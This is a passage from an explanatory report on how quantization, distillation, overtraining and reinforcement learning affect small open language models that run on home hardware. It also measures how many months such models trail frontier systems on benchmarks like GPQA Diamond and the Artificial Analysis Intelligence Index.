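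A tight limit on output length hides some of the capability lost to compression. Raising Qwen3-32B's limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the 16-bit model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The 2-bit model wrote much more with the higher limit but scored about the same.

They also built a program that detects loops. When it finds one, it accepts the model's answer if the model has already given one, and otherwise has the 16-bit model start the problem again. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. Someone who compressed the model because the 16-bit version didn't fit can't use the restart step.

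It is less clear whether 4-bit models also produce longer reasoning. Liu and colleagues saw no increase. Lian and colleagues, who tested newer models, measured 4% to 14% more reasoning tokens with the better compression methods. In one of their tests, a 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to finish a set of problems that took the 16-bit version 285, so the longer reasoning had offset the whole gain in speed.

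### Long documents, tools and agents

Long inputs test a compressed model differently, because it has to find the right details in a lot of text. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on finding facts in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, checking claims about whole novels, and writing biographies and stories. At 8 bits the average loss was below one point. At 4 bits it was 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with BNB-nf4, which was the default in some popular software.

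Some models lose far more than the average on particular tasks. With the 4-bit format BNB-nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a multilingual search for facts in long texts, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6 on the same task. Losses grew with the length of the text and were generally larger in languages other than English. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but a user who wants a model to read a long contract in Hindi has reason to prefer 8-bit weights.

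Compression can cause an agent to make more mistakes without lowering its final score, because agents can recover from some of them. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested compressed models on simulated customer-service calls for a telephone company. Gemma 4 31B completed 66.7% of tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, not a significant change. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. This share did not change at 8 bits.

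The final score stayed flat because the test allowed ten failed calls per conversation. When the researchers counted only conversations with two or fewer failed calls, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind. The stricter count would better reflect a real system that locks an account after three errors.

Qwen3.6 27B showed no such damage, calling missing tools in fewer than 0.5% of cases at either precision. Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization mostly multiplies mistakes a model already makes. The results for Gemma 4 31B fit that conclusion, since almost every missing tool the 4-bit version called was one the original had also called by mistake. But a smaller Gemma 4 model made nearly as many of these errors at 16 bits and got only slightly worse when quantized, so a high initial error rate suggests a risk of damage but doesn't reliably predict it.

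*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with programming agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it. None of the four models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits, although Qwen2.5-Coder 32B fell from 13.9% to about 11%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 27 problems at 16 bits, 17 without running any code and 10 after testing. With AWQ it solved 25, all after testing, so an agent without a way to run its code would have done far worse.

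Small experiments on agents need careful reading because their results can reverse when the instructions change. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tested how well two older models recovered when a tool briefly stopped working. With one set of instructions, Qwen2.5 7B's recovery rate was 50 percentage points higher at 4 bits than at 8 bits. With another set, it was 35 points lower. Each comparison used ten tasks.

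### A large model at 2 bits or a small one at 8

A 32-billion-parameter model at 2 bits and an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits both need about 8 GB by the memory rule, so a 12 GB graphics card could run either. Alimaskina and colleagues did not test 8 bits, but the losses at that precision are so small that the small model's 16-bit scores can be used in place of its 8-bit scores.

| Test | Qwen3-32B at 2 bits | Qwen3-8B at 16 bits |
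|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 59.1 |
| MATH-500 | 65.0 | 92.4 |

The two models do equally well on easy multiple-choice questions, but the small model does clearly better on hard ones. The test used plain GPTQ, and the researchers expect that more advanced compression methods could narrow the gap.

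At 3 or 4 bits, the choice between a larger model and a smaller, less compressed one is closer. In a study by Liu and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen 32B at 3 bits had no advantage over a 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, which needs about as much memory. The 32B model averaged 69.7 to 71.3 on the five reasoning tests, depending on the compression method, and the 14B model averaged 70.6 to 72.9. The study also points out that 32-billion-parameter models at 3 bits beat a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits by about 17 points on LiveCodeBench, though both take up about 14.5 GB, but few people would run the 7B model at 16 bits.

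Kim and colleagues found that whether a smaller model with more bits per weight beats a larger one with fewer depends on the task. On the 2025 AIME, a math exam, Qwen3-8B at 8 bits consistently beat Qwen3-14B at 4 bits while using a similar amount of memory. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge, larger models at 4 bits were generally the better use of memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that more parameters hold more facts, while long calculations need precise weights.

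Training for low precision can reverse the result at 2 bits. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model that Nvidia cut from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion by removing some experts and narrowing others. Nvidia then stored the experts at about 2 bits and most other parts at 4.5 or 8.5 bits. It used distillation on about 26 billion tokens to recover some of the lost accuracy. The file shrank from 148 GB to 22 GB.

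| Test | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, 16 bits | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, 2-bit experts | Qwen3.6 35B A3B, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 53.9 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 70.0 | 66.8 | 48.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy (factual recall) | 21.8 | 16.9 | 19.5 |

On most tests of agents and reasoning, the 2-bit model beat a Qwen model that needs 70 GB at the precision Nvidia tested. But compression lowered its score on factual recall by almost a quarter, which put it behind Qwen. These are the developer's own tests, and the list of individual scores leaves out the newer Qwen3.8 27B. Cutting the model to 74 billion parameters also took about 64 hours on 128 server chips, so an enthusiast could not do this step on a gaming card, although the card could run the resulting model.

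Theoretical work supports this. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) estimates that, for models trained to run at low precision, the best use of 8 GB of memory is 2 bits per weight if the values a weight can take are evenly spaced, and 1 bit under a more flexible scheme. According to *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), the best number of bits for a given amount of memory falls as training compute increases. If more developers follow Nvidia's example, the models that fit on a gaming card could have two or three times as many parameters as those of 2026.

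### Published scores and the version people run at home

Developers usually publish scores for the 16-bit model. In Nvidia's report, a chart of accuracy against memory shows most rival models with the accuracy of their 16-bit version but the size of their 4-bit version, a combination that no downloadable file has. Nvidia did publish separate scores for the two versions of its own model, which few developers do.

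The studies above suggest that compressing a model of about 30 billion parameters into a good 4-bit file lowers its scores on ordinary tests by up to two points. That loss would add at most a few weeks to home-runnable models' lag behind the frontier, unless progress on the test has been very slow. The loss is probably larger for long documents and unattended agents, but nobody has measured it for the best home-runnable models of late 2026. The newest home-sized models in these agent studies are Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6.

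In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes using Qwen models in a small software business. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still doesn't trust the model to work unsupervised. Ellis says its worst traits are infinite loops and a risk of invented facts, which "show up most when you quantize it down to fit a consumer GPU".

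This is one person's experience, not a controlled comparison. The part about loops agrees with *Right On Q*, which found that 16-bit models almost never got stuck repeating themselves, while models compressed to 2 or 3 bits, though not to the 4 bits most people use, did so much more often. The evidence on invented facts is mixed. Nvidia's 2-bit model recalled fewer facts than its 16-bit original, but on questions it couldn't answer correctly, it was slightly less likely to make up an answer.

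Published scores are probably least reliable for models run on phones. On a phone with 8 GB of memory, the model has to share that memory with the operating system and other apps. The owner therefore has more reason to compress the model below 4 bits per weight, and the smallest models lose the most capability when compressed that far.

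## How small models are trained to match older large ones

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when it was one of the largest open models. It correctly answers about half the questions on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Qwen3.6 27B came out in April 2026 with a fifteenth as many parameters, and Alibaba Cloud reports that it scores 87.8% on the same test. In a 2026 conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman said that the new 27B models are better than the old 405B one, though he didn't say on which test. He is clearly right about scientific reasoning but probably wrong about stored facts, because of how developers train small models.

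### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary training, a program shows the model real text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next. In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the smaller model (the student) learns to match them. At each position in the text, training reduces this quantity:

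distillation loss = Σ p(teacher) × ln(p(teacher) ÷ p(student))

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The opposite of hot is". The teacher gives "cold" 90%, "cool" 8% and "warm" 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. The loss is then 0.25. The student learns that "cold" deserves more probability. It also learns that "cool" is a better wrong answer than "warm", which it would not learn from the word "cold" alone.

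Full distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which usually means the developer must run the teacher. A simpler method needs only text from a strong model. The developer has that model answer many questions, throws out the bad answers, and trains the small model on the rest. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models this way, by training Qwen and Llama models on solutions written by its much larger R1. The solutions include all the intermediate steps, so the small models learn how to work through problems as well as the final answers.

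This kind of training can leave traces in a model's mistakes. Two models trained separately rarely give the same wrong founding year for an obscure museum. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a rare fact wrong. For models from different companies, the median was zero. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max 36% to 50% of the time, which suggests that Baidu trained it on text from several other models. Some other suspicious pairs had only about twenty shared errors, too few to rule out coincidence or a mistake that both models learned from a popular website.

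### More training data per parameter

Researchers commonly describe a model's loss, or prediction error, with a formula like this one:

loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

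That rule doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who wants a model to fit on a gaming card can make it smaller and train it for much longer than the rule suggests, which is called overtraining. Epoch AI has collected the figures for many models.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
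| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 438 |

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 32B on more text than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, but with only a tenth as much computing. By the Chinchilla rule, a model of about 170 billion parameters would have made the best use of that much computing. Alibaba gave up some capability to get a model a fifth of that size.

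In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open models had grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022, and that recent models used 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Mixture-of-experts designs probably account for part of that growth. Kimi K2, for example, had 484 training tokens per active parameter but only about 16 when all its parameters are counted.

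More data shrinks only the second term of the formula. The first term depends on the model's size and stays the same however long training lasts, unless better methods, such as improving the data, change the constants. Developers now filter their text more carefully, and some have a language model rephrase good sources. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists this rephrasing among recent advances in open models and notes that it works better than repeating the same text.

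### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning lets a model improve without a teacher's answers. The model attempts a math or programming problem many times, and a program checks each result. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the size of the push depends on how an attempt compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of rewards

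If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A weak model can therefore get stuck on hard problems, and training it on a teacher's written solutions can help some of its attempts succeed.

Models trained this way tend to reason at length before they answer, which helps on hard problems. Design for Online's *Qwen* and *Qwen3.6 27B (Non-reasoning)* republish Artificial Analysis's scores for the same model with reasoning on and off.

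| Test | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 82.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 21.6 | 13.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 34.8 | 21.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 67.6 | 45.7 |

Turning reasoning off barely changes the small model's GPQA score, which is still more than 30 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B's. Most of that improvement must come from training, although a model with reasoning off can still write some steps in its answer. On the other tests, especially the command-line tasks, the small model depends much more on the extra tokens it generates when reasoning.

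### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly small models catch up with larger ones. They define a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. To estimate it, the researchers trained six reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve for how loss falls with size. They fitted a second curve, using stronger models, for how test scores rise as loss falls. The second curve converts a model's score to a loss, and the first converts that loss to a size. Density is the effective parameter count divided by the actual one, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

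Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. In the later journal version, which covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, the doubling time is 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model could shrink from 405 billion parameters to 27 billion in just under 14 months without losing capability. Qwen3.6 27B came out 21 months after Llama 3.1 405B, so its success is consistent with the law.

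Readers have good reasons to be careful with the number. The reference models are tiny, so the team had to extrapolate the sizes it assigned to large models. The team also develops MiniCPM, one of the densest models in its own ranking, and used MiniCPM's training data for the reference models. The law covers only base models, before reinforcement learning and without long reasoning. It also relies on five well-known tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and programming, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models to such tests.

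The cost of reaching a given score has fallen more slowly than the number of parameters needed. A doubling every 3.5 months means that the parameters needed fall about elevenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost for open models about threefold a year. That estimate includes every token a model wrote during a test, and newer models write many more. For a home user, a capable model now fits on a much smaller card but may take longer to answer.

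### New tasks and familiar ones

A small model can score higher on a test just because the questions were in its training data. *The Contamination Paradox* suggests that this matters less for heavily overtrained models, because whether a model memorizes a test depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorizing the test reduces the training loss. Small models should therefore be less prone to memorizing tests than large ones.

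A subtler problem is that developers know which tests people look at and can train on similar material without ever using the test itself. Testing a model on new questions can distinguish learning from memorizing. Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released in April 2025, scored 70% on AIME 2026, held the following year. The model had clearly learned to solve contest problems, but the score doesn't show whether it improved at very different tasks.

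Comparing models within one family gives a better idea of how far the gains spread. The table compares Qwen3.6 27B with Qwen3.5 397B, a much larger model from the previous generation, using figures from Alibaba Cloud and Qwen's model page.

| Test | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.3 | 52.5 |
| SkillsBench (agent tasks) | 48.2 | 30.0 |
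| GPQA Diamond | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| SuperGPQA (questions from many academic fields) | 66.0 | 70.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24.0 | 28.7 |

The small model does better than the large one on programming and agent tasks, where a program can often check the result and developers can create as much practice material as they like, but worse on tests that need broad knowledge. This looks like a large improvement in particular, useful skills, but the small model does not fully replace the large one.

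### How many facts fit in a parameter

Skills can be compressed in a way that facts can't. Someone who learns the rules of multiplication can multiply numbers they have never seen, but no rule gives the year a particular museum opened. Storing a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and better training can't reduce that by much.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on controlled sets of facts. The models stored up to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when their weights were quantized to 8 bits. At that rate, a 27B model can hold 54 billion bits and a 405B model 810 billion. If the weights are compressed to 2 bits, storing facts at that rate would use every bit and leave no room for anything else, which may be why Nvidia's 2-bit model recalled fewer facts.

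The same paper estimates that 14 billion bits, about a quarter of those 54 billion, are enough to hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But real models also use their parameters for language and reasoning, and they store a fact only after training on it many times. Li cites a less optimistic estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

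Li tested open models on about 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones showed no statistically significant improvement over older ones of the same size. Scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, whereas the densing law would predict 1.29. On GPQA Diamond, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Li's fit predicts that a 405B model will score about 19 percentage points higher on the factual questions than a 27B model, regardless of when either was made. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts the score better than the active parameter count.

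*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post by Benjamin and Lawrence on the forum LessWrong, found that about 9% of the original questions in Li's study were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that a scoring choice greatly inflated Li's estimates of how large closed models are. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and later removed 89 faulty questions. Li's finding that factual recall has not improved among models of a given size held up in every check Benjamin and Lawrence ran. This doesn't prove that small models have no room for more facts, because developers may see little value in training them on obscure ones.

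Longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact, because the model produces its reasoning from its weights and the prompt. If neither contains the museum's opening year, the model can only narrow the range and guess. Reasoning can still help a model retrieve something it has stored but doesn't recall at once. Across 30 pairs of models in Li's study, reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average, with most of the gain on moderately hard questions and none on the most obscure ones. A small model can look up facts it lacks, for instance in a copy of Wikipedia saved on the same computer.

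### If the training of large models stopped

If small models owe most of their progress to larger ones, a halt to frontier training would eventually slow that progress too. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 provides the clearest evidence of this dependence. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone and another on R1's written solutions, a method called distillation. The distilled model solved 73% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell much faster than the cost of reaching low scores, and suggested distillation as one possible reason.

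Other evidence suggests that small models depend less on larger ones. Xiao and colleagues found that only one of several small models made by distilling or pruning larger ones, Gemma 2 9B, had a higher density than its parent. They suspect the others needed more training. They attribute most of the rise in density to larger and cleaner training sets. Building these sets doesn't require a stronger model, although developers increasingly use one to filter or write the text. Reinforcement learning can also make a student model better than its teacher at tasks that a program can check.

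Outsiders can't determine how much each cause contributes, because developers rarely publish their training data. A halt in new large models would probably slow the progress of small ones only gradually, since the existing large models would still be available to train them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is still well ahead of the best models that run on home hardware, and anyone with a large enough server could still use it to train smaller ones.

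A data-center shutdown would be a much bigger obstacle, because it would also take away the machines that train small models. Training Qwen2.5 32B took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one RTX 5090 265 years at its peak 16-bit speed. Further training of an existing model takes far less computation. Training a 27B model on 100 million tokens of a teacher model's answers would take about 11 hours at the same speed, though the card's 32 GB of memory would limit training to a small set of added weights. Hobbyists could therefore keep adding skills to existing models at home, but they could not train a new 27B model from scratch.

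## How many months home-runnable models trail on general benchmarks

A model's lag is the difference between two dates:

lag = date the model reached a score − date a frontier model first reached that score

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released on 15 July 2025, fits on a gaming card and scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. In data collected by Epoch AI, the first frontier model to do at least as well was OpenAI's o1, dated 5 December 2024, which scored 75%. EXAONE therefore trailed o1 by 222 days, a little over seven months.

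The measure is coarse because frontier scores rise in jumps. Before o1, the highest score in the same data was 62%, so the lag of every small model that scored from 63% to 75% is counted from o1's release. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus scored 69% and came out on 30 April 2025, which gives it a lag of 146 days, shorter than that of the higher-scoring EXAONE.

The lag also grows until a better small model comes out. On 14 July 2025, Phi 4 Reasoning Plus was still the best small model on this test and was 221 days behind. Some estimates measure the lag up to the day a model is released and others up to the day of measurement, so they can differ by months.

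### What fit on a gaming card in 2025

The main study of home-runnable models is by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, from August 2025. They estimated that a top gaming card, storing a model at 4 bits per parameter with room for 8,000 tokens of text, could hold up to 28 billion parameters if it was an RTX 4090 and 40 billion if it was the newer RTX 5090. They then fitted one straight line to the record scores of small open models over time and another to those of frontier models, and measured the average time gap between the two lines.

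The study made this comparison on four measures. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are tests with fixed answers. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests, including those two. On LM Arena, people choose which of two anonymous answers they prefer, and their votes produce Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. The table gives the study's average lags, followed by a date match for the best small model in its data.

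| Measure | Average lag, from trend lines | Best small model | First frontier model to match it | Lag, from dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74 | o1, 75 | 7.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 82 | o1, 84 | 7.3 months |
| Intelligence Index | 6.3 months | Qwen3 30B A3B (July 2025), 53 | o3-mini, 55 | 5.9 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months | Qwen3 30B A3B (July 2025), 1,382 | o1, 1,398 | 7.8 months |

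Epoch AI summarized the result as a lag of 6 to 12 months. The 12-month figure comes entirely from LM Arena, but matching dates there gives a lag of less than eight months.

Some of the study's choices made the lag look longer. It left out any model whose weights did not fit entirely on the graphics card, although a PC can keep part of a mixture-of-experts model in ordinary memory. It also set aside about 7 GB for the key-value cache, while Qwen3.8 27B needs about 0.3 GB for the same 8,000 tokens at the same precision. But Somala and Emberson warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

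### Why a trend line can give a different answer

On 29 July 2025, the best small model on LM Arena had 1,382 points and the best frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 1,458. The frontier had been gaining about 80 points a year, so a simple division gives:

(1,458 − 1,382) ÷ 80 = 0.95 years, or 11.4 months

Matching dates gives a lag of 7.8 months for the same small model, because the first frontier model to reach its score was o1, in December 2024. The two estimates differ because the frontier climbed the 60 points from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in less than four months, which would have taken nine at its average pace. Dividing by the average pace overstates the lag when the frontier has just sped up and understates it when the frontier has just slowed down.

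The number of months also depends on which years set the assumed pace of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The same gap in scores therefore equals about half as many months at the newer pace. Date matching avoids this problem because it uses only the scores frontier models had reached by each date.

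Trend lines are even less reliable as forecasts. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a line to the shrinking lag of open models and projected that it would reach zero around that date. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### Large open models by the same measure

To compare models that took different tests, a researcher needs a common scale. Epoch AI builds one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with item response theory. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, this statistical method comes from education, where it compares students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every test at the same time. In its usual form, the method assumes that:

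expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here s describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that since January 2023 the best open models of any size had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it repeated the analysis for January to May of that year and found a gap of four months, or 8 points.

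The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also compares the 8-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

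In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) matched dates on the Artificial Analysis index, using the 23 of 324 open models that had set a new open record on it. Their lags ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, with the longest for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Mozilla matched dates using data from the research group METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

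| Period or date | Measure | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average, 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Intelligence Index v4.1 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| 3 December 2026 | Progress Index v1 | 93 days | Raschka |

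Three to four months is a fair summary of the lag on general benchmarks, though the stricter rule gives a longer one. The lag can also be longer on tests of single skills. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos, with a similar lag in cybersecurity.

Epoch AI's May 2026 data also includes a home-sized model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. It came out on 25 February 2026 with an ECI of 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level ten months earlier, when it was released on 16 April 2025. The best open model of any size on the day Qwen 3.5 Flash came out was Kimi K2.5, with 148.2. GPT-5 had passed that level between six and seven months earlier, so the home-sized model was almost four months further behind than the large one.

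These ECI figures are rough. The uncertainty range for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141 to 151, and frontier models took more than nine months to get from the lower score to the higher one. Part of that uncertainty shifts all models' scores in the same direction, so comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the range implies.

### Three snapshots of one index

On the Intelligence Index, small models seem to almost catch up in the summer of 2026 and then drop sharply in the autumn. The April and August rows below come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a July report by Artificial Analysis (2026), and the programmer Willison (2026), who reported the Qwen3.8 27B result on 17 August.

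| Date | Index version | Home-runnable model | Large open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 4.0 | Qwen3.5 27B, 42 | GLM-5.1, 51 | 57 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | Qwen3.8 27B, 52 | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| November 2026 | 5.0.1 | Qwen3.8 27B, 20 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Above 46 |

The home-runnable model was 9 points behind the large open one in April, 5 behind in August and 26 behind in November. The April figures were out of date by the end of that month, when Kimi K2.6 had reached 54 and GPT-5.5 had reached 60.

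Willison called Qwen3.8 27B "truly astonishing" in August, and its score on that month's index justified the praise. It tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, and came within a point of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Comparing the dates when models reached similar scores also gives a short lag. According to yaroslavvb, no closed model had reached even 51 on version 4.1 of the index before GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so Qwen3.8 27B was at most five and a half months behind closed models when Willison wrote.

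The model's weights did not change between August and November, so its drop from 52 to 20 comes entirely from the new index. An earlier reset, from version 3 to version 4.0 in January 2026, lowered the top score from 73 to 50 or less, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis rebuilds the index when the best models score close together near the top of the old tests.

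### What the rebuilt index measures

Version 5.0.1 has almost nothing in common with version 4.1. The weights for version 4.1 come from a June post by Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for version 5.0.1 come from its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Subject | Version 4.1, June 2026 | Version 5.0.1, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | GDPval-AA 20%, τ³-Bench Banking 14% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
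| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.1 16%, SciCode 8% | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond 6%, CritPt 6% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, hard part of CritPt v2 10% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam 12%, AA-Omniscience 12%, AA-LCR 6% | HLE-Diamond 10%, AA-Omniscience v1.1 15% |

The rebuild removed GPQA Diamond, on which Qwen3.6 27B had scored almost the same as a model fifteen times its size. In its place, Terminal-Bench-Science tests models on research tasks carried out on a computer. In AA-Briefcase, an agent works on a business project that spans several weeks, with thousands of source files and up to 500 steps per task.

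Agent tasks' share of the index rose only from about 50% to 60%, so harder tasks and stricter marking probably matter more. In FrontierCode, a code change that fails a single essential check scores zero. AutomationBench gives no credit if the model breaks a rule, such as changing a record it should have left alone. A model has to meet every criterion to pass a GDP.pdf task, and the 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages of documents.

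The gap between models widens on long tasks because errors add up. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. If a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, the better model finishes it 61% of the time and the weaker one 22%. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so actual gaps should be smaller.

Difficulty alone also changes the score gap. The next table applies the item response formula, with s = 1, to two models whose capabilities are always one unit apart.

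| Difficulty of the test | Weaker model (capability 1) | Stronger model (capability 2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| 1.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 7 points |

Easy tests and extremely hard ones both hide the difference between these models. A gap in points means little unless the reader knows how difficult the test is, because the gap between the same models can be eight times as large on one test as on another.

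### How much of the new gap is real

Scoring the same models on both versions of the index separates the effect of the new tests from real progress. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 and 20 on the two versions. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is a newer model than August's Kimi K3, so the 26-point gap in November reflects both the new index and Moonshot's improvements.

If the new index were simply a harder version of the old one, hard enough to lower Qwen3.8 27B from 52 to 20, the formula gives a rough estimate that Kimi K3 would have fallen from 57 to about 23, shrinking the gap between them to 3 points. The actual gap is 26, so the added difficulty can't explain it alone. Either Kimi made real progress, the new tests favor large models, or both.

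Claude Fable 5, a closed model released in June, scored higher than Kimi K3. According to Raschka's count, no closed model reached the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro until 1 September. The improvement from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro was therefore equal to almost three months of progress at the frontier.

The new tests probably matter too. Small and large models scored about the same on some tests in the old index, which brought their totals closer together. The new index is also harder to prepare for. Artificial Analysis said in September that it was adding more private test sets to prevent gaming, and that tests with private tasks or answers had already made up 40% of the index before that update.

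Open models seem to lag further on private questions. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The post covered open models of all sizes. If small models depend more on tuning for known tests, as Epoch AI suspects, their lag should increase more on private questions.

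A low score on the new index also describes less precisely what a model can do. In the *AA Intelligence Index* breakdown in Raschka (2026), Mistral Large 4's total of 26 combines 40.6 for office work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model with a total of 20 may be quite useful for some office tasks while failing nearly all the science ones.

### The lag in December 2026

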